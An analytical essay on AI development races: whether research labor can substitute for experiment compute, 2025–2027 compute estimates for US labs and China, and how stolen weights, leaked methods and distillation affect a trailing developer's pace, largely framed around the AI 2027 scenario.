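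An online commenter offered a separate argument against a low elasticity. The formula treats the two inputs alike, so a shortage of labor should cap progress just as a shortage of compute does. By his estimate, compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labor by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labor would now be so scarce that more chips would barely help, and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but that share has been growing. Davidson found this compelling where K stands for total compute, but weaker where it stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed much less.

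Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. The AI Futures Model's 0.87 is inside this range. He describes the difference between the two ends as small until research labor has grown about 100,000-fold, but it is already noticeable at 1,000 times the labor, where the formula gives a pace of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0. A follower with the same labor as the leader but half the experiments would go at 57% of the leader's pace in the first case and 71% in the second.

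Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Ho's estimate for software efficiency, about 15%, falls within that range, and Davidson doubts that he and Epoch AI disagree much about the outcome. They disagree more about the reasons. Those reasons matter for a trailing developer because the leader can extend its lead much less if a chip shortage stops a software explosion early.

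In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, five AI researchers estimated how fast progress would become if research labor grew 900-fold while compute remained limited. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast as before, and they stressed how unsure they were. If labor and compute have equal weights and there is no other penalty, those answers correspond to elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to about 0.93. These figures don't establish the elasticity, because some of the shortfall from a 900-fold speedup must come from the difficulty of working in parallel.

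### Whether small experiments are enough

By 2026 the dispute had narrowed to whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. The coauthors include Davidson, who has criticized Whitfill on this question, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They accept that the limited data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but they do not know whether experiments need it. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, yet researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and further research might improve the methods for doing so.

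Past algorithmic advances have not settled whether research labor can replace experiment compute. The LessWrong commenter who disputed Josephson's essay on those advances also examined the experiments behind it. The underlying study classed only one of the advances it tested, multi-query attention, as dependent on compute. That method makes a model cheaper to run and is not meant to make it more accurate, so a small-scale test of accuracy could not show whether its benefit depends on scale. The commenter accepted that the versions in modern AI systems probably owe something to larger experiments, but thought researchers might have found them through small experiments and careful extrapolation.

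### Experiments that could measure the elasticity

No published trial has varied research labor and experiment compute separately. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers compute budgets of randomly chosen sizes and comparing how many software improvements each produces. They also propose testing how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The second study is difficult for anyone outside a leading company, because testing a method at the frontier requires a training run of that size.

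Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labor and compute across teams, which would be expensive, or using AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. Their cheapest option is to survey research managers, who would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

Under the formula, an elasticity of 1 means that the gain from doubling both labor and compute equals the product of the gains from doubling each alone. The combined gain is larger than that product if the elasticity is below 1 and smaller if it is above 1. With equal weights, doubling the researchers makes progress 1.37 times as fast at an elasticity of two thirds, 1.41 times at 1, and 1.46 times at 2. No manager could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. A 100-fold increase in labor would make progress 3.3, 10 and 30 times as fast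 at the same elasticities, which is easy to tell apart. Only AI agents could supply that much labor in a trial, and they would have to be good enough for the result to apply to real research.

AI agents may not yet be able to do open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that gave frontier agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, and six days. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. Every agent had a compute limit, but the test did not compare different limits, so it shows a weakness in the agents and not the effect of scarce compute.

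Companies could provide evidence without running a trial by reporting how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports. If a company minimises its costs, these shares show how much each input contributes at the margin. Researchers could use changes in the shares as prices move to improve on Whitfill and Wu's estimate.

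### What developers with few chips have achieved

Chinese developers are something like a natural experiment, since they have skilled researchers but far fewer chips than their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If such companies kept pace by thinking harder about fewer experiments, that would be evidence for a high elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute.

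DeepSeek is the best example of research labor making up for less compute. Its researchers developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, a simpler way to train a model by trial and error. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its model that reasons at length before answering, with about 4 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's guess for OpenAI's o1, the first such model, is ten times that, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks.

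A shortage of compute may have encouraged this work. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho suggests that a company with few chips has more reason to try an unproven method that might save compute, and that it loses a smaller training run than a leading company would if the method fails. But he thinks the compute-rich companies probably find new methods faster overall. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. He expects efficiency to narrow a tenfold compute gap, but probably not to close it.

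Public statements by Chinese companies do not suggest that there is an easy substitute for chips. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. His remark does not show how much of that gap comes from a shortage of compute, and a company that wants more chips has an interest in stressing how far behind it is.

R1's small training run is also weak evidence about whether research labor can replace experiment compute. The compute for a final run reflects how efficient DeepSeek's methods had become, not how many experiments its researchers needed to find them. Better evidence about the elasticity would be DeepSeek's experiment compute and the size of its research staff, compared with the progress it made. At MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs took only a minority of research and development compute, so their researchers evidently still relied on experiments,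 but this doesn't show how many experiments each researcher needed.

The companies differ in pay as well as chips. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and about $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China, the American salaries are about twice as high, and Ho thinks the American companies probably have the strongest staff. If so, a comparison that attributes the whole gap in progress to compute would overstate the importance of chips. Copying has the opposite effect on the comparison, because it spares the follower some experiments.

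The raw record does little to constrain the elasticity. Under the formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's experiment compute and an equal staff would do research at 23% of the leader's pace if the elasticity were two thirds, 32% if it were 1, and 43% if it were 2. Modest amounts of copying could make up the difference between these figures. A steady lag can occur at any of the three values, so observing one does not help to distinguish them.

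The Chinese record also comes from a period when people did most of the research, so DeepSeek's supply of researchers did not depend on its chips. Ho expects leading companies to widen their advantage within a few years by running more AI researchers, even if the compute gap stays the same. A high elasticity of substitution would then help the follower less, because it would also be short of the research labor that could replace its missing experiments.

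## How large the compute gaps are in fact

Most of the calculations so far assume that the leader has two to five times as many chips as the follower. Estimates published in 2026 let us check those numbers against real developers. The table shows that AI 2027's totals have been fairly accurate. The ratio between a leader and a follower is much harder to measure, because it depends on whose chips one counts.

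| Quantity | AI 2027 forecast | Estimate in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| World compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running | About right |
| World compute, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 52 million sold, 32–41 million running (extrapolated) | Low for chips sold, about right for chips running |
| Leader's share, end of 2025 | 9% | 11–15% of running chips | Slightly low |
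| Leader's share, end of 2026 | 14% | 17–22% of running chips (projected) | Probably low, not yet measured |
| China's share | About 12% | 8–15% at the end of 2025, about 9% in late 2026 | About right, then high |
| Part of China's compute in one project | Almost half by mid-2026 | No estimate | Cannot be checked |

### The world total

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Data centers need time to install new chips, so about 16 million were running by then if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Dean's forecast of 18 million falls between the estimates of chips sold and chips running. The difference between 18 and 20 million is small compared with the uncertainty in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, where most 90% intervals span a factor of about two.

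Compute has since grown faster than the 2.25-fold a year that Dean expected. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts recent growth at 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring total sales to about 52 million H100e at the end of 2026. With the same installation lags, 32 to 41 million would be running. A rougher count also exceeds Dean's 40 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, on top of the earlier 20 million, before counting Google's chips or anyone else's. Part of the 23 million was still a forecast in the autumn, because it includes Nvidia's new Rubin chips and the company had recognised no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

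### The largest American developers

Epoch AI published estimates in September 2026 of how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column gives each central estimate as a share of the 12 to 16 million H100e then running.

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
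| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

Dean's 9% of 18 million comes to 1.6 million H100e, close to the figure for OpenAI, which is one of the better-supported estimates. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A second method, based on the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, gives 1.64 million H100e. The Anthropic figure is less well supported because it relies on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's,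 although its chips may have been cheaper and its growth concentrated late in the year.

By these figures, OpenAI's closest rivals in compute were in the United States. OpenAI had about 1.1 times DeepMind's compute, though the intervals overlap so much that DeepMind may have been ahead. OpenAI had 1.5 times Anthropic's compute and 2.8 times SpaceXAI's.

Only projections are available for the end of 2026. Outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach five to six gigawatts each. Epoch AI calculates that this would roughly quadruple OpenAI's compute, to about 7 million H100e, because newer chips do more computation per watt. That would be 17–22% of the chips likely to be running, or 13% of all chips sold, so Dean's 14% looks low as a share of running chips and about right as a share of chips sold.

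### China's total

China's share is less certain, partly because some of its chips arrive illegally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a study which found that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, so the total would be about 2 million H100e. Varying only the smuggled part gives a total of 1.6 to 2.9 million, or 8–15% of the chips sold worldwide. The 12% share that *AI 2027* gives China would have been 2.2 million.

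Epoch AI also traced chips through customs records and found that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a larger estimate for 2026. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, it estimates that China can use 4.6 million H100e, including 1 million that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds. Dean's forecast implies almost the same number, 4.8 million, which is 12% of a world total of 40 million. But the world total is now larger than he forecast, so 4.6 million is only about 9% of the total.

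ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works backwards from demand, estimating how much computation Chinese AI services need and then allowing for idle chips. It assumes that 10–30% of installed chips are working at any moment, with a central value of 20%, and a change of one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100e. If the total is demand divided by this percentage, the central estimate is about 3.7 million H100e, with 7.4 million at 10% utilization and 2.5 million at 30%. The central figure is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate of 3.6 million excluding foreign clouds, but the threefold range is too wide to confirm that estimate.

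China may also have chips that outsiders have not counted. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems.

Some published shares are much higher because they measure something else. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the United States about 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China 15%, but it sorted them by location rather than by user. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reported for the state-run *Global Times* that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave China 21% and the United States 46%. Wu's figures cover computing capacity in general, not only AI chips.

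### Chinese chips and export rules

Until 2025 China relied mainly on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. Washington then tightened the controls on one of them, the H20, and Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter ending in July 2025, according to the earnings report quoted in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has since become China's largest source of AI compute, measured by rated speed. One of its executives claimed that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions.

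Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips are together worth 880,000 H100 equivalents, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output and at most 6% at the extremes of the estimate. AI 2027 assumed that China would gain 2 million Huawei chips between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but averaging Epoch's two annual figures gives about 1.15 million for those twelve months.

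High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint on Huawei's chip output. About half of its 2026 chips use slower memory, which is suited to reading a model's input. Generating text needs faster memory, so these chips would be less useful for running AI researchers that write and reason at length. Another 430,000 chips use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

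American export decisions can therefore change China's total more quickly than Chinese factories can. Since January 2026 the US government has been willing to consider applications to sell China the Nvidia H200, which matches the H100 in processing speed and has faster memory. The seller must show that American buyers will not go short, and the chips must be available for independent testing in the United States. The Commerce Department also caps the total processing power shipped to China at half of what American customers receive from the same chip model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would provide more than three times as much compute as Huawei's 2026 output.

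### What counts as a developer's compute

The estimates above depend on several choices about what to count, and each choice can change a ratio by more than its statistical uncertainty.

The amount of compute a company owns is a poor guide to how much its AI lab uses. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly 5 million H100e. That was almost three times as much as OpenAI had, nearly all of it rented from Microsoft, Oracle and others. But DeepMind shares Google's chips with the company's advertising systems and cloud customers, and probably gets less than half of them.

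Renting also lets compute move between rivals quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI). That is about half the compute xAI was using at the end of 2025 and a quarter of what Anthropic was using. Chinese companies can rent too. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an online analysis, estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold through 2025 are available to rent. China could have rented at most that much, which is far more than the 1 million it is thought to use.

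A developer may also earn money from chips it does not control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on compute equal to perhaps 25% of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI does not pay for it, but includes the equivalent compute in Anthropic's total because Anthropic does.

Estimates of research speed should exclude the compute that serves customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025 and the rest for research and development. Dean had expected serving customers to take only 30%. OpenAI therefore had about 0.9 million H100e for research and development, rather than the 1.2 million that Dean's split would give.

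Finally, developers differ in the quality of their chips. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that, by the same customs data, China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute. Chinese chips pose the same connection and software problems that DeepCent faces in AI 2027, and according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

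The compute gap may be wider than the gap in rated speed when developers use their chips to run AI researchers, because that work also depends on memory. On Epoch AI's newer index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when total rated speed grew 2.6-fold. A developer whose chips are older or have slow memory misses much of that gain.

### One company or a whole country

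The table compares OpenAI's projected 7 million H100e at the end of 2026 with five definitions of its Chinese rival. The first two use the Institute for Progress's estimates. The next two apply fractions from AI 2027 to the chips inside China. The fifth assumes that one company has a quarter of those chips, which is generous, since China's four largest owners average about 16% each in Dean's figures for 2024. The last column uses an exponent of 0.72, the sum of AI 2027's exponents for AI copies and experiment compute, and assumes that both sides have equally good AI.

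| Chinese rival | Compute (H100e) | OpenAI's advantage | Rival's pace ÷ OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips in China and all rented foreign compute | 4.6 million | 1.5 | 74% |
| All chips in China | 3.6 million | 1.9 | 62% |
| One project with 75% of the chips in China | 2.7 million | 2.6 | 50% |
| One project with half of them | 1.8 million | 3.9 | 38% |
| One company with a quarter of them | 0.9 million | 7.8 | 23% |

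The same chip estimates are therefore consistent with a follower working at three quarters of the leader's pace or at less than a quarter of it. AI 2027's 2:1 ratio falls between the second and third rows. That ratio is a reasonable estimate for a nationalised Chinese project but a bad one for the companies that exist now.

The two countries' shares, 72% and 10%, give a ratio of 7.2. This is close to the figure in the last row only by coincidence, and it would describe the race only if each country pooled its chips.

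The other choices also change the ratio. Suppose the project in the third row served few customers and spent 80% of its compute on research, while OpenAI still spent half. OpenAI's advantage in research compute would fall from 2.6 to 1.6. If the project's mixed hardware also delivered only 70% as much of its rated speed as OpenAI's chips do, the advantage would rise to 2.3. Nobody has measured the research share or the delivered speed for a Chinese project.

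There is some evidence against a high research share in China. The Institute for Progress puts the United States' advantage at 16-fold in compute for training AI and 7.2-fold in total compute. If the two figures are comparable, China devotes a smaller share of its chips to training than the United States does, whereas AI 2027 predicts that a centralised project would devote a larger share.

There is no public sign of centralisation on AI 2027's scale either. In that scenario, China's Centralized Development Zone has 2 million H100e in February 2027. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. The site holds an estimated 81,000 H100e, about 7% as much as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Matching the zone would take about 25 such sites.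 China could be hiding a larger site, and a project could work across several sites, but China looks very unlikely to build a single complex of the zone's size by February 2027.

### Whether the gap is widening

The compute gap between the United States and China is widening. The United States received 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% of the compute added since 2022. The difference in growth is greater at the largest sites. The record for the most powerful AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Inner Mongolia site will grow only from 81,000 to 141,000 H100e by early 2028.

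The gap between OpenAI and China as a whole has changed even faster, because OpenAI's compute has been growing faster than the world's total. The table leaves out foreign compute that Chinese companies rent, since there is no matching estimate for 2025.

| End of year | OpenAI (H100e) | All chips in China (H100e) | OpenAI ÷ China | AI 2027's leader ÷ China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.7 million | 2.0 million | 0.9 | 0.8 |
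| 2026 | 7 million | 3.6 million | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 2027 | About 20 million | 6.0 million | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The last row assumes that OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts, in line with its forecast of "low double-digit" capacity, and that chips keep getting more efficient. The Chinese figures for 2026 and 2027 come from the Institute for Progress, and the 2025 figure is derived from Epoch AI's, so some of the change between the first two rows may reflect different methods. Including rented foreign compute, China has 8.8 million H100e at the end of 2027, and OpenAI's advantage falls to 2.3. That is still larger than AI 2027 expected, mainly because Dean assumed that China's compute would grow as fast as the world total. If the world total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, 8.8 million H100e would be about 7% of it, compared with 13% in his forecast.

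These projections depend on policy. The Institute for Progress expects about 65% of China's compute in 2027 to come from American-designed chips. It also expects China's rented foreign compute to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, and it wants the US government to restrict that access. Looser export rules would matter more. If China had bought 3 million H200s in 2026, and none of them were already in the estimate of 4.6 million, it would have had 7.6 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI. Smuggled memory would help much less. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

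OpenAI's growth might not last either. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling their compute every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Well before then, they would have to buy out other users or wait for chip production to grow, and total spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leaders' compute grows only as fast as the world's, their advantage over China will widen only if China's compute keeps growing more slowly than the world's.

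China's six leading companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they have less money to spend on catching up. A Chinese project with enough chips to match AI 2027's DeepCent would probably need the state to pay for the chips or take them from other users.

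## What stolen weights and copied methods do to a follower's speed

Even with equally good AI, a Chinese company with an eighth of OpenAI's chips would do its own research at less than a quarter of OpenAI's pace. Its models could still improve as fast as OpenAI's if it copied what OpenAI had found. A follower that received every new method three months late, and had enough chips to use it in training, would stay three months behind however few experiments it ran.

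Three things can be copied, and they help in different ways:

| What the follower copies | What it gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The leader's model as it stood on one date, without the cost of training it | Every later version, and the methods for making one |
| Methods | The leader's algorithmic progress up to the date of the leak | A model, until it finishes its own training run |
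| Outputs, as training data (distillation) | Part of the leading model's skill, for less training compute | The rest of that skill, and the methods behind it |

None of the three supplies chips, so the follower's own hardware still limits how many AI researchers and experiments it can run.

### What weights are worth on the day of the theft

Stolen weights replace the AI that a follower was already using for research, so its research speeds up by the ratio of the stolen model's multiplier to the old AI's multiplier. In AI 2027, Agent-1 has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, and stealing it would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. This implies that China's own AI was contributing almost nothing. If Chinese models already gave a multiplier of 1.2, the theft would speed up research by 25%.

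A follower that steals the leader's weights also avoids a training run. The AI Futures Model's equations, applied separately to a leader and a follower with equally good software, imply that a follower with half the leader's chips would do research about 19% faster with the leader's weights than with a model it trained itself. With a fifth of the chips, the speedup would be about 50%.

### The theft of Agent-2

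In AI 2027, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, although Chinese spies have probably kept up with OpenBrain's methods for years, so leaked methods alone do not close the gap. China's leaders expect only one chance to steal weights, and they have to choose between taking Agent-1 at once and waiting for a better model. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples OpenBrain's research speed.

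By then, DeepCent's own AI would have been about as good as OpenBrain's was in August 2026, when OpenBrain's multiplier was between 1.5 and 2. Agent-2 therefore makes DeepCent 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before. With half of OpenBrain's compute and equally good AI, DeepCent would still reach only about 61% of OpenBrain's pace, based on the exponents implied by AI 2027.

OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so the stolen copy is out of date almost immediately, and in March OpenBrain builds Agent-3. The table shows what would happen if DeepCent kept using Agent-2 without improving it. The last column is calculated from the scenario's multipliers and the 61%, and does not appear in AI 2027.

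| 2027 | OpenBrain's multiplier | Multiplier from the stolen Agent-2 | DeepCent's pace ÷ OpenBrain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3 | 3 | 61% |
| March | 4 | 3 | 46% |
| June | 10 | 3 | 18% |
| August | 25 | 3 | 7% |
| September | 50 | 3 | 4% |

In the scenario, DeepCent avoids most of this decline by training Agent-2 further, and its multiplier reaches 10 by August. But OpenBrain makes most of its progress after the theft. Interpolating between the scenario's multipliers gives OpenBrain about 56 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress from February to August, with about 33 of those in the last two months. If DeepCent is two months behind in August, it has made the other 23 months' worth, or about 41% of what OpenBrain made. That roughly matches the scenario's statement that DeepCent moves at half the pace.

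### In what sense the gain fades

A calculation can separate the effect of the theft from the effect of the chips. If DeepCent retraced OpenBrain's path at 61% of OpenBrain's original speed and learned nothing more from spies, then in the six months after February it would make the progress that OpenBrain made in 3.7 months. In August it would be 2.3 months behind, close to the two months in the scenario. Without the theft, it would have started six months behind and ended more than eight months behind. This calculation does not appear in AI 2027, and it leaves out the growth in both developers' compute.

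In both cases DeepCent falls about 0.4 months further behind OpenBrain every month. The theft removes six months of lag once but doesn't change how fast the lag grows back. However, the theft increases DeepCent's speed by a larger factor as time passes. Starting from Agent-2, DeepCent would have a multiplier of about 9 in August. Without it, the multiplier would be about 2, the level OpenBrain had reached around the end of 2026. The theft would have made DeepCent 1.5 to 2 times as fast in February and more than four times as fast in August.

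The date of the theft also matters, because the lag grows again afterward. If China had taken Agent-1 in mid-2026, DeepCent would have been about five months behind in August 2027.

AI 2027 includes only one successful theft of weights. In an online discussion of the forecast, one defender argued that OpenBrain's security had improved and that a follower only two or three months behind would gain too little from a second theft to justify the effort. The security argument is stronger, because taking OpenBrain's best model in August 2027 would make DeepCent 2.5 times as fast, a bigger immediate gain than it got from stealing Agent-2.

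### Leaked methods and the cost of catching up

A leaked method helps the follower train a better model with the chips it has. RAND, a policy research organisation, estimates that from 2012 to 2023 the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. It concludes that theft or leakage of the methods behind these gains could save a rival years of work.

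How much time a rival saves through theft depends on how far behind it is. A follower that trails by six months can gain at most six months of the leader's progress from a complete leak, which at RAND's rate is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much training compute. A country without a serious AI project could save years, but in AI 2027 Russia's spies get little use from the methods they steal because Russia has no such project.

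RAND's figure measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a result that a developer has already achieved. At a threefold annual gain, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need about 27 months to match the leader's present model. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, on several benchmarks after 4.3 months, with perhaps a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1. This is probably partly because a follower that knows what to aim for can catch up much faster than the long-run trend, and partly because R1 matched o1-preview only on the skills that the benchmarks measured.

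Falling prices may support the same conclusion. AI 2027 cites an estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls about 50-fold each year. This is the price of using a model, not training one, and the drop partly reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins, so it is at most loose evidence of how quickly followers catch up.

The follower still needs time to apply what it learns. Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives the example of a company that understands a new model's methods on release day but needs three months to train its own, while the leader keeps improving. Working out which methods matter takes longer. With little public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, about seven months after its release.

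Ho doubts that leaked and published methods can offset a tenfold gap in compute, partly because they flow both ways. Researchers move from large companies to small ones and back, and leading developers read the papers and examine the models that their followers publish. The effect on the gap depends on how much more the follower learns than the leader does, and a leader who is truly ahead has less to learn.

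Chinese developers also copy from one another. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, finds that most Chinese labs publish their models' code and weights, which lets them work close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. If one company's experiments spare the others the same work, each benefits from more experiment compute than it owns, and the compute gap between OpenAI and a single Chinese company overstates the follower's disadvantage. But sharing weights does not pool chips for a training run, so it is a weaker form of the centralisation that AI 2027 describes.

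### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. This requires only access to the strong model, which a company usually sells to the public. According to Ho, Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, while developers have distilled R1 into smaller models using about 4 billion tokens.

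Ho's evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. Models distilled from R1 needed several times less initial training than ordinary models to reach the same score on a test of graduate-level science, and over a hundred times less on a mathematics test. The savings are smaller across a broad range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but its developers also used techniques other than distillation.

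Distilled models also lose ability as they get smaller. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, the ones it uses at any one time, and scores 71.5% on the science test. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. On the mathematics test, R1 scores 97.3% and the 1.5-billion model still scores 83.9%, so a narrow test can make a small copy look much closer to the original than it is.

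Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. He also expects a follower to have to do its own large-scale training by trial and error, because imitation alone probably won't teach a model to reason in many different settings.

Distillation saves compute only in training, so it speeds up research by a smaller factor than the saving. In the AI Futures Model's equations, a threefold saving in training compute would make a fully automated follower's research about 30% faster by giving its AI better research taste. The follower would have no more chips for experiments or for running AI researchers unless it moved the saved chips to those uses.

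### How far behind followers are

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so comparing open-weight and closed models gives a rough measure of how well followers keep up. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

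*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did as well as a model released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer such simulations.

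An online analysis, *How far behind are open models*, counts the months between a closed model first passing a certain benchmark score and an open model passing it. It covers 17 benchmarks and reports public ones, whose questions developers can see, separately from private ones. The table adds two narrower comparisons from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Comparison | Follower's lag | Source |
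|---|---|---|
| General capability, open-weight, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, open-weight, since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, Chinese against American, since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Index of hacking skills, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
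| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models* |

Copying is the most likely reason these lags are so much shorter than the compute-only equation predicts. The evidence is mixed on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so followers have caught up somewhat on its tests. But on the 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

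These figures count the months since the leader reached the follower's current level. Nobody can yet measure how long followers will take to match today's best models. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

A short lag can still leave a follower with noticeably less help from AI. Staff at leading companies say AI speeds up their engineers fourfold, while Kokotajlo's lower estimate is twofold. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues used imply that, with a lead of 8 index points, closed models would speed up engineers 2 times as much as the best open-weight models if the fourfold estimate is right, or 1.4 times as much if the twofold estimate is right. A follower that could buy access to the leader's public models would avoid most of this disadvantage and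 trail only by whatever the leader kept for itself.

### Why the measured lag may be too short

Companies use their best models internally before they release them. AI 2027 notes that R1 appeared only a month after the full version of o1, but OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and had a model about as good as R1 some months before the launch. AI 2027 expects a delay of a few months between internal results and release, which will grow as companies focus on speeding up their own research.

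In an extreme case from the scenario, OpenBrain in May 2027 still has not released Agent-2, which it was using in January, or Agent-3, its superhuman coder from March. Its best public models belong to the Agent-1 generation. If DeepCent published a model based on the stolen Agent-2 that month, a comparison of public models would put China ahead, even though OpenBrain was progressing several times faster than at the time of the theft. Followers also have unreleased models, but when a company publishes its weights soon after training, its internal models are less far ahead of its public ones.

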